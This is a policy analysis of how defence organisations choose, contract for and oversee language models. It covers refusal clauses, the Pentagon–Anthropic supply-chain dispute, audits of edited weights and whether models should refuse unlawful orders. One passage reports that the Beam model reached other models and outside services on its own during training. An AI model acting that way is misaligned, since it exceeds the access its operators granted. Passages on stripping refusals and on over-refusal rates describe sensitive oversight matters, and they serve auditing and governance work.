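Suppose a personnel office wants a chatbot that answers questions about leave, pay and postings. Its users have a network connection, and almost any recent model can answer their questions. A wrong answer about leave is annoying but usually correctable, particularly if the reply links to the regulation. A leak would be more serious, because the requests contain personal details about service members and their families.

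A vendor-hosted service in a government cloud is the best choice for this office. The Pentagon already offers three such services on GenAI.mil, so the office can switch if one vendor leaves. The office also needs no engineers of its own, and no ally has to share the service.

Light use costs little. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate about $249 per user per year for 25 questions each workday at 2025 public prices. At two questions a day, the cost would be about $20 a year. They estimate $6,273 for an agent that carries out 25 multi-step tasks a day, so the office should reconsider if it later wants the assistant to update records as well.

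The office should keep the model's standard refusals, because nobody doing personnel work has a reason to ask about explosives. It should still test how the model handles a few sensitive topics. A sergeant might ask how to report a sexual assault or what to say to a suicidal colleague, and a model that changes the subject could do real harm.

### Intelligence analysis on a classified network

An intelligence unit wants help with captured documents, phone records and reports in several languages. Its analysts work in a building with a secure network, so the model can run on large servers. The work is hard enough that using a model a few months behind in capability would matter. Mistakes could start an international incident, the model is likely to refuse requests often, and a leak could get informants killed.

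The unit's best choice for its main model is a vendor's closed model with a copy of the weights inside the network. This gives analysts nearly the best capability available, keeps their requests from the vendor, and prevents the vendor from changing a filter during an operation. The model will still refuse some legitimate questions, and the vendor could stop supplying new versions.

An American open-weight model on the same network would help with both problems. In the invented example, the closed model refused 100 of 1,000 requests. Suppose the software passes those to the edited open-weight model, which refuses 10 and gets 10 of the other 90 wrong. Together, the two models would produce 50 wrong answers and 10 refusals, which is better than the open-weight model alone. If the vendor left, the open-weight model could handle all requests, with some loss of quality.

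This arrangement also sends the second model requests that the first was right to refuse. Only analysts whose work requires the second model should have access to it, and a reviewer should see every request that reaches it. The software should show the analyst which model wrote each answer, because answers from the second need more checking.

Beam is one candidate for the second model. Its 501 billion weights take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, so it needs a server with several large AI chips. Help Net Security reported that during training with web access, Beam began to consult other language models and outside document-reading services on its own. An isolated network would prevent this, but the unit should test whether Beam still wastes time trying to reach them. If the open-weight model does as well as the closed one on the unit's own test for two updates in a row, the unit could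 make it the main model and save the vendor's fee.

Partner agencies complicate the choice because their analysts may not be able to use the vendor's model. In that case, the unit could give them access to the open-weight model and share finished reports from the vendor's model.

### A medic's aid on a disconnected laptop

A medic who may have no signal for days wants to ask a model about drug doses and wound care. This rules out any hosted service. It also rules out most closed models, since vendors like OpenAI don't put them on field devices. The medic is left with a small open-weight model or a contractor's version of one.

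Small models lag further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model running on one top gaming graphics card, which is more powerful than an ordinary military laptop, could match frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

EdgeRunner 20B also had some of its worst results on the combat medic questions. At the high reasoning setting, it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5. The absolute scores are private, so that could mean 17 wrong answers in 100 instead of 10, or 51 instead of 30. At the low setting, the two models were about even. EdgeRunner 20B made fewer errors at the low setting than at the high one, though the difference could be chance. More reasoning also takes longer, so a medic has no obvious reason to use the high setting.

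But the medic can't reach GPT-5 in the field, so the force should compare the model on the laptop with memory and a paper handbook. It could give medics simulated casualties to treat, let half of them use the model, and record how long each group takes and how many mistakes it makes.

Until a trial shows otherwise, the model should act as a search tool for approved medical references stored on the laptop. It would find the right page and display the original text, where the medic would read the dose. This needs less capability than answering from memory, and the medic still gets the page if the model refuses to comment. The most urgent procedures should be available as fixed pages that open with one tap, because a casualty who is bleeding heavily can't wait two minutes for a reply.

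A contractor or a central medical office should maintain the model, and somebody has to update each laptop by hand when it returns to base. Since the references are not secret, the force could give allied medics the whole package, and a lost laptop would reveal little about the force if it held no patient records.

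## Contract terms: who sets the limits on military use

A contract can forbid an intelligence unit from using a model in ways the software allows, or permit questions the model refuses to answer. The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" when it wanted ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, and Albergotti reported that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. Such a term lets an analyst ask about drone targets but does not guarantee that the model will answer, so an operator that cares about both permitted uses and model refusals has to negotiate both.

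### Six clauses

| Clause | What a contract with a vendor should settle | What an open-weight licence usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful use, or a list of forbidden uses with the disputed words defined | Every use, or every use outside the maker's list |
| Interpretation | Who decides a doubtful case, how fast, and what happens in the meantime | The operator decides, and the maker can object if it finds out |
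| Model changes | The exact version, notice of a new one, and the right to keep the old one | The downloaded file never changes, but nobody promises a successor |
| Monitoring | What the vendor may see, and who checks what it can't see | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | Months of notice, and help with moving to another model | Nobody can take the file back |
| Remedies | A deadline for repairs, a lower fee until then, and a right to leave | None |

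The wording of the permitted uses deserves the most time. Anthropic's contracts prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans". An analyst whose file of foreign phone records includes a few American numbers can't tell from that phrase how many Americans must be included for the surveillance to count as "mass", or whether it matters that their records were collected unintentionally. A definition could refer to the number of people, the purpose of the search and the legal authority for the data.

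An "any lawful use" term avoids those questions but raises others. Government lawyers normally decide what is lawful, and if the work is classified, a court may never hear of it. The parties should also agree whether "lawful" refers to the law when they sign the contract or when the model is used. If it refers to the law at the time of use, Congress could widen or narrow what the contract allows without either party's consent.

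Even a careful definition leaves doubtful cases, so the contract should name the people who decide them, give them a deadline, and set a default in case they miss it. For example, if the vendor has not answered within four hours, the operator may go ahead and the two sides review the case afterwards. Michael complained that the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its limits. With a deadline and a default, a commander would at least know what to do if the vendor did not answer.

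A vendor that can't see how its model is used has to trust the customer to respect the contract's limits. An inspector with a security clearance whom both sides accept could read a sample of the logs and tell the vendor how many breaches the sample contained, without revealing what the customer's analysts had asked.

Notice periods should reflect how long it takes to replace a model. The Pentagon's migration away from Claude was scheduled to take about seven months, so 30 days' notice would have been nearly useless. A notice clause can't bind a government that orders a vendor to stop, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but it can require the vendor to tell the customer about such an order immediately.

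### Licences for open-weight models

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence that allows any use, including military use. OpenAI can't revoke the licence for users who comply with its terms. An operator therefore gets roughly the terms that the Pentagon had to negotiate with closed vendors. But the licence also excludes any warranty, so nobody is obliged to fix the model if it misreads map references.

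Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Like a closed vendor, the maker of an open-weight model can waive a restriction for some customers and keep it for everyone else.

The maker of an open-weight model can hardly check whether an operator on an air-gapped network follows the licence. To enforce it, the maker would have to learn of a breach, probably through a leak, and then sue a defence ministry that could withhold the evidence as secret. Anthropic was not much better placed with Claude Gov, because it couldn't verify compliance with its usage policy either, but it could refuse to deliver the next version. A maker that publishes the weights of its next model makes them available to everyone, including customers who broke the last licence.

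An operator that buys a tuned model from a contractor should also read the base model's licence. If that licence forbids military use, the contractor has no right to permit it, even in its own contract with the operator.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models, according to The Intercept. Anthropic's agreement, awarded in July, was worth up to $200 million over two years. At the time, the Pentagon did not regard Anthropic's usage limits as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of what followed the award.

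In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March.

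On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. Six days later, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. He presented them as conclusions about how the models behave and where they fail, and said he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

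Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

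Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

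Negotiations continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September to end all its work involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

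### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Trump's order. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and relied partly on its own filters and staff to enforce limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms and to try to resolve the government's dispute with Anthropic.

Three days after signing, the parties added wording on surveillance. OpenAI says the new text rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Data brokers sell phone location records, so a ban only on collecting such data would have little effect if the department could buy it instead.

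Some former officials doubted the agreement. One who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) in March that the reference to "intentional" surveillance was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract really excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, since they would need such tools for the war against Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

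The word "intentional" has a legitimate purpose. Foreign intelligence often sweeps up some Americans' calls by accident, and a ban without that word could stop the analyst from opening the file of phone records. But the word does not specify what the analyst may do with the American numbers in the file. A better clause would require analysts to mask those numbers until someone with legal authority approves a search.

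### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under both Section 3252, a defence procurement law, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that the court was reviewing only the FASCSA designation. The company had challenged the Section 3252 designation in California.

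| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must have bad intentions | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | Against the Pentagon, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions provisionally on 26 March and permanently in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, while Anthropic had openly argued over contract terms. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work. Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, provided the required risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence.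 Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during a war.

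In September, the majority held that Hegseth needed only reasonable grounds for seeing a risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) cites two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, like Section 3252, required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority no longer relied on the idea that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and found it enough that the company had trained Claude and could in theory influence it through updates.

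Both pieces of evidence are disputed. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the civilian version of Claude, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. As for the operation, Lin found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude.

The ruling also gives refusals new legal significance. If a few refused questions can count toward finding a supplier a risk, other vendors should worry too, because all 31 public models in EdgeRunner's test refused some of the veterans' questions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A vendor that trains its models to refuse some military requests would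 be wise to list those requests in the contract, so that the department can't later claim it didn't know about the refusals.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

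Until the court decides, contractors have to comply with the FASCSA designation even though the other designation is blocked. They don't have to remove Claude from their products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, as Mondaq points out. But a contractor that waits for that notice may have little time to find a replacement.

### Whether a company should set limits beyond the law

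Voters can remove a government, and their representatives can change the law, but neither group can change an AI company's usage policy. The company can rewrite it overnight or be bought by someone with different views. If ten suppliers each added their own limits, a commander would have to remember which model allowed which task. An enemy could read the published policies and plan around them.

Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. Khlaaf, who worries about models with too few safeguards, also dislikes companies making decisions about warfare that she considers the duty of states.

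This argument is convincing against a vendor that wants to approve operations one by one, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond its usage policy. The argument is weaker against a written limit, because elected officials and their appointees can read the limit before they sign, and if they accept it, the government has made the decision.

Anthropic's first argument is that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", as Amodei wrote to the Pentagon. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and combine them with court files and social media posts. Analysts could once do this for a few hundred people, but a model could do it for millions. Legislators neither foresaw this nor voted to allow it, yet a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit it until they changed the law.

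On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. Manufacturers routinely state what their products can't safely do, and a crane maker that does so isn't claiming a veto over construction. If the Pentagon disagreed, it could buy another model, as Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the appeals judges in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

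MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief by seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Anthropic estimated that reinstating the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

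Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance need different solutions. The weapons limit is about reliability, so the parties could agree on a test and drop the limit once a model passes. The surveillance limit depends on what people think the law ought to be, which no test can settle. A company has less authority to decide that question than to judge its own product, though its case for setting a limit gets stronger the longer Congress leaves the gap in the law open.

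Both sides accept that a company may decline to sell. It is harder to decide what should happen once the military depends on the product. By February 2026, Claude was running on classified networks and in contractors' software, so the Pentagon couldn't switch suppliers immediately. The two sides should agree on limits and a long notice period before the military starts using a model, when either can still walk away easily.

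### The disputed clause on refusals

The "any lawful use" term governs what people may ask the model. In early 2026, the Pentagon also tried to set a standard for how often the model would answer. On 8 September, The Intercept published part of contract document P00003, which required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", the models with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase, and the Pentagon denies that any active contract with the company contains it, but the documents leave some doubt. The Intercept had requested only final, executed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate document, dated 6 February, agreeing to the contents of P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation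 hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said that this version was not final and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

A mistake is plausible because a draft and a final text can have the same number, and an official could easily release the wrong file. OpenAI and the Pentagon also give the same account. But both had reasons to disown the phrase once it became public, and neither had produced the correct version by the time the article appeared. The Intercept also has a conflict of interest, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The blacked-out section of the 27 February agreement has the same heading, so outsiders can't tell whether a different standard replaced the phrase.

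### A refusal clause that someone could test

Even if OpenAI had signed it, so vague a phrase would have been hard to enforce. A clause that both sides could test might look like this:

> The operator will put 400 legitimate questions and 200 forbidden requests to the model version named in Annex A, with the filters, instructions and reasoning setting listed there. The model may refuse, deflect or leave blank no more than 12 of the legitimate questions, and no more than four in any of the eight fields of work. It must refuse at least 190 of the forbidden requests. At least 90% of its answers to the legitimate questions must be correct, as judged by experts.

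The limit of 12 refusals in 400 questions allows for chance. Suppose the operator can tolerate a model that refuses up to 5% of such questions. If the limit were 20, which is 5% of 400, a model that really refuses 6% would have nearly a one-in-four chance of passing because of a lucky selection of questions. With a limit of 12, a model with a true rate of 5% would pass only about 4% of the time. The vendor therefore has to aim lower than 5% to be safe. A model that refuses 2% would pass the overall limit about 94% of the time, while one that refuses 3% would pass only a little more often than it failed.

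The limit for each field protects small groups of users. A model that refused ten of the 50 questions on bomb disposal and nothing else would meet the overall limit but would be of little use to the people who needed it most.

The annexes should also define each kind of reply and specify who labels them. Two people could label every reply independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The vendor shouldn't see the questions in advance, but if only the operator sees them, it could choose unreasonably hard ones. A neutral organisation could hold the questions and give the vendor 40 similar examples.

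If a new version fails the test, the operator could keep using the old one at a reduced fee while the vendor has 60 days to improve the new one. If the new version fails again, the operator could leave the contract, and the vendor would help it move to another model.

A vendor could accept such a clause without giving up its safeguards, because it would negotiate the list of forbidden requests. OpenAI, for instance, could ask for the list to include requests to track Americans without legal authority. If the Pentagon objected to forbidding a particular request, the two sides would find out before signing.

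## Approving and overseeing the model inside a defence organisation

A contract can settle what a vendor's model may refuse, but if an operator can change refusals itself, somebody inside the organisation has to decide who may do so. Suppose a bomb-disposal office wants a model that will discuss detonators. An engineer with access to the weights could remove the refusals in an afternoon, put the modified model on the office's server and tell nobody. If a clerk in the same building later got instructions for a pipe bomb from that server, an investigator would find no record of anyone approving the change.

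### What the rules require

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a policy for AI across the military and intelligence agencies. In Britain, all Ministry of Defence staff must apply the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states party to the protocol to review new weapons.

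None of these texts mentions a language model's refusals, so an operator has to work out how they apply.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon systems that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, with new tests after changes | Whether a chatbot that ranks targets is part of a weapon system, and whether a learned refusal is a safety feature |
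| NSPM-11 | AI that the government can steer and that no company can disable or alter without its approval | Who inside the government may do the steering |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | A responsible senior officer, legal advice, approval according to risk, and tests after updates | Whether removing refusals raises the risk rating |
| NATO's principles | Clear human responsibility, with appropriate judgement and care | How to achieve this |
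| Article 36 | A decision on whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Whether software that only advises people counts, and whether an edited version is new |

A chatbot that ranks drone targets for an analyst is not obviously a weapon system, even though people may die because of its ranking. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, an engineer who edited such software would be modifying a weapon, and the directive's testing rules would clearly apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

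The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version that autumn, so anyone approving a system should ask for the current text. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by about 3 October. Some of these methods may be classified, and an operator can't assume they cover refusals.

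Congress may add further requirements through the defence authorisation act for 2027, which was still unfinished in October. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reported that the Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests. The 2026 act already required the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. An approver should check whether a model with changed refusals counts as a new model under that framework.

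NSPM-11 also affects the refusals an agency wants to keep. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system on which a mission depends, and an official could argue that a refusal the vendor trained into the model does this. An agency that agrees with a refusal should therefore state in writing that it knows about the refusal and has approved it.

The British rules, JSP 936, are more detailed, but a cover note describes them as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools are unfinished. A British approver should therefore ask which requirements a project already meets. The rules cover language models used for personnel work but not common office tools whose output carries little risk, so a unit might avoid the whole process by describing an edited chatbot as an office tool.

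### An owner and a list

One named person should be responsible for the model's refusals and approve every change to them. That person should not report to the engineers who make the changes or to the commander who wants the answers. Each major organisation in the British ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each officer oversees all of their organisation's AI, so they would probably need to delegate the details of refusals. Under JSP 936, when a system is handed over, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk before using it. The bomb-disposal office should not pass an edited model to an infantry unit without that step.

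An owner can easily start approving changes without properly reviewing them. An auditor can check for this by looking for approvals dated after the new version went into service, or for an owner who has approved forty changes and rejected none.

The owner then needs a list of which refusals to remove and which to keep, with the people each decision covers.

| Kind of request | Who gets an answer |
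|---|---|
| How a captured detonator works | Bomb-disposal staff |
| What the law requires before a strike near a hospital | Everyone |
| A search of phone records that include Americans | Analysts who state their legal authority, with a later review |
| How to hide the fact that a strike hit a hospital | Nobody |

A list with only the entries "allow violence" and "forbid crime" would be too vague to use, because engineers would have to guess where an ambush or a forged radio message belongs. The owner can find vague entries by having an engineer, a lawyer and a user separately sort the same thirty sample requests. If they disagree about eight of the thirty, the list needs rewriting before anybody edits the model.

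Under JSP 936, the most serious projects go to one of the ministry's top civil servants for approval or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while an organisation can approve moderate and minor risks itself. A project's risk rating depends on the risk that remains when all the safeguards work. If a project has counted the model's refusals as a safeguard, removing them should raise the rating and may move the decision to a higher level. A project team in a hurry has a reason to overlook this, so the approval form should include a question about whether the model's refusals have changed.

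### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Britain has joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. A chatbot that answers questions about staff leave clearly falls outside the article. A model that proposes targets is a harder case, because it may be a means or method of warfare even if a person makes every decision. A cautious state would review it, and review it again when somebody removes refusals that affect which targets it proposes.

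JSP 936 requires legal advice at the start of every AI project and at relevant later stages, regardless of what Article 36 covers. A change in what the model refuses should count as one of those stages. The lawyer should read perhaps fifty pairs of replies from the old and new versions, because a supplier's statement that the model "supports lawful operations" contains almost nothing to review. An auditor should be suspicious of a legal opinion that omits the model version or quotes no replies.

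Lawyers may also have little time. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems under which legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". The memo does not cover chatbots, but if the Pentagon adopted the same rule for them, someone would have to decide whether removing refusals is a material change. It should count as one, because a moderate edit made the model that FitzGerald and colleagues tested answer most of the veterans' questions.

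The memo notes that delay can also be dangerous, and it allows temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is manageable. Ten named people in the bomb-disposal office could use the edited model for sixty days while testing continues. On day 61 the software should automatically switch them back to the old version, so that the approval does not continue just because nobody ended it.

### Tests and records

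JSP 936 requires testers to check both old and new behaviour whenever a team updates an AI system. To check refusals, the operator can rerun its two-sided test after any change to the weights, the filters or the standing instructions.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which is about American defence, proposes organising such evidence around explicit claims. For example, one claim might be that the bomb-disposal version refuses to help conceal a war crime, supported by evidence that it refused 198 of 200 such requests. When an engineer installs a new version, the claim stays on the list without evidence until somebody repeats the test, so a missing test is easy to see.

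A short daily check can catch unreported changes to the model. Suppose the approved version always refuses a set of twenty requests, and the check sends all twenty. If an unapproved edit made the model answer each one 20% of the time, the chance of it still refusing all twenty would be 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%, assuming the replies are independent. The check would miss a change confined to a subject that none of the requests covers. Testers should also run it from an ordinary user's account, since a model can pass in the laboratory and behave differently behind the filters that staff use.

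The record for each version should give the checksum of the weights, the filters and instructions, the approver, the test results, the units allowed to use it and the date approval ends. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for programmers. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It also requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction doesn't apply to an analyst's chatbot, but the Pentagon could keep similar records for a chatbot's refusals.

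An auditor can check whether the records are accurate by taking five laptops from a unit and comparing the checksums of the models on them with the register. Even one unlisted version shows that models are reaching users by some other route.

### Incidents and withdrawal

The owner can test whether anybody reads the log by having an authorised colleague type a few suspicious requests and timing how long the reviewers take to ask about them. If nobody has asked after a month, the owner can conclude that the log is being kept but not reviewed.

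Staff should report harmful refusals as well as harmful answers, such as when a model refuses to tell a medic a drug dose or advises an officer on hiding evidence. Existing definitions of an AI incident may not cover the second case. The White House memorandum defines the response to AI incidents in terms of degraded performance, lost data and leaks, but an edited model that helps with a crime may be performing as its engineers intended. An operator should therefore add help with unlawful acts to its own definition.

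Staff may file few reports because the model works well or because they don't bother to report problems. The owner can use the log to help tell which. If it shows 300 refusals of legitimate questions in a month when staff reported only two, the owner should make reporting easier, perhaps with a button beside each reply.

JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The operator has to define those bounds in advance. For example, it might suspend an edited version after one confirmed case in which the version helped with a serious crime, or after two failed daily checks in a week. The duty officer should be able to suspend a version without anyone else's approval, but only the owner should be able to restore it.

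A unit may come to depend on the edited model so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off when something goes wrong. The owner can find this out earlier by having the unit work with the previous version for one morning every quarter. If a commander keeps postponing the exercise, the unit is probably already too dependent.

### Whether a model should refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot shipwrecked sailors. *The Law-Following AI Framework* restates a 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should also refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people they work for. They argue from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law developed on the assumption that an agent remains bound by the law, so that nobody can profit from a crime by getting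 someone else to commit it. Somebody who delegates the crime to a machine that isn't bound in this way escapes that check.

This argument is especially strong in an armed force. A commander who wants to bomb a village for revenge normally needs analysts to find it, planners to schedule the attack and a crew to carry it out. Any of them might object or tell somebody who will. If a model does the work of twenty analysts, twenty fewer people can object. Training the model to refuse such requests would restore a little of that resistance, even when the user is the one committing the crime.

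Researchers call a machine's justified refusal "intelligent disobedience", a term borrowed from guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command to step into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) concedes that "no harm" has no clear definition in current systems and looks to outside laws and regulations to supply one. A guide dog can see the traffic, but a chatbot often doesn't have the facts on which those laws depend. A hospital, for example, is normally protected from attack, but it can lose that protection if the enemy fights from it and ignores a warning. A chatbot can't tell whether there are gunmen on the roof or whether anybody gave the warning.

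The model can therefore help when it should refuse, or refuse when it should help. An officer who intends a massacre can describe the village as an ammunition depot and get a plan, while an honest officer who describes a lawful attack bluntly may get a refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) also reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Such a model might refuse to help a soldier get round an unlawful standing order.

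Wrong refusals also matter more because unlawful requests are rare. If ten of 100,000 requests to a planning tool were unlawful, a model that refused 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones would correctly refuse nine requests and wrongly refuse about 5,000. Users would soon demand a way round the refusals. Some wrong refusals would come during an attack, when users have no time to rephrase a request.

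Now suppose the model refuses only requests for help with acts that would be unlawful in any circumstances, such as killing prisoners or falsifying a report on civilian deaths. It might catch only six of the ten unlawful requests, but wrongly refuse one lawful request in 10,000, or ten in all. A user who met a refusal would then have good reason to take it seriously. These invented figures show why a narrow set of refusals can be worth keeping even if a broad one is not.

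Another objection is that responsibility lies with people. JSP 936 describes humans as "unique moral agents" who remain accountable for the lawful use of AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that American commanders and operators who use autonomous weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But commanders also remain responsible when a lawyer or pilot objects, and no one proposes to forbid lawyers or pilots to object. Still, if a model refuses most unlawful requests, tired officers may start to treat an answer as legal clearance. The screen should display a plain warning that it isn't, and training should include cases in which the model helps with something unlawful.

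The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as the people through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective". Under that definition, a model that refuses to plan the murder of prisoners doesn't interrupt the chain of command, though some officials may feel that a machine undermines it by refusing an order.

The best policy is therefore to keep refusals for acts that no context could make lawful and remove most of the others. The remaining refusals protect against a rogue officer, but not against whoever controls them. A defence minister who wanted help with a crime could order a version of the model without them, which is another reason to record every change where outsiders can eventually read it.

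### What replaces a refusal

When an operator removes a refusal, it should decide who will notice the requests that the model used to turn down. For most doubtful requests, the software could ask the user to state the legal authority and the purpose, then answer the request and send the user's statement to a reviewer. For a planned strike, a legal adviser could approve the request before the model replies. A crew under fire can't wait for a lawyer, so commanders have to settle those cases in advance through the rules of engagement and training.

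Human approval may take more time than planners expect. If a model proposes 80 targets a day and a lawyer needs 20 minutes to review each, one day's targets take nearly 27 hours to review, which is more than three working days for one person. A unit with only one lawyer has to review fewer targets or spend much less time on each.

A hurried approver may click "yes" without considering the proposal. The owner can see this in the log if the typical approval takes four seconds. The owner can also mix a few plainly unlawful proposals into an exercise and count how many the approvers catch. If the approvers miss half, the unit has replaced a weak check with one that may be no better.

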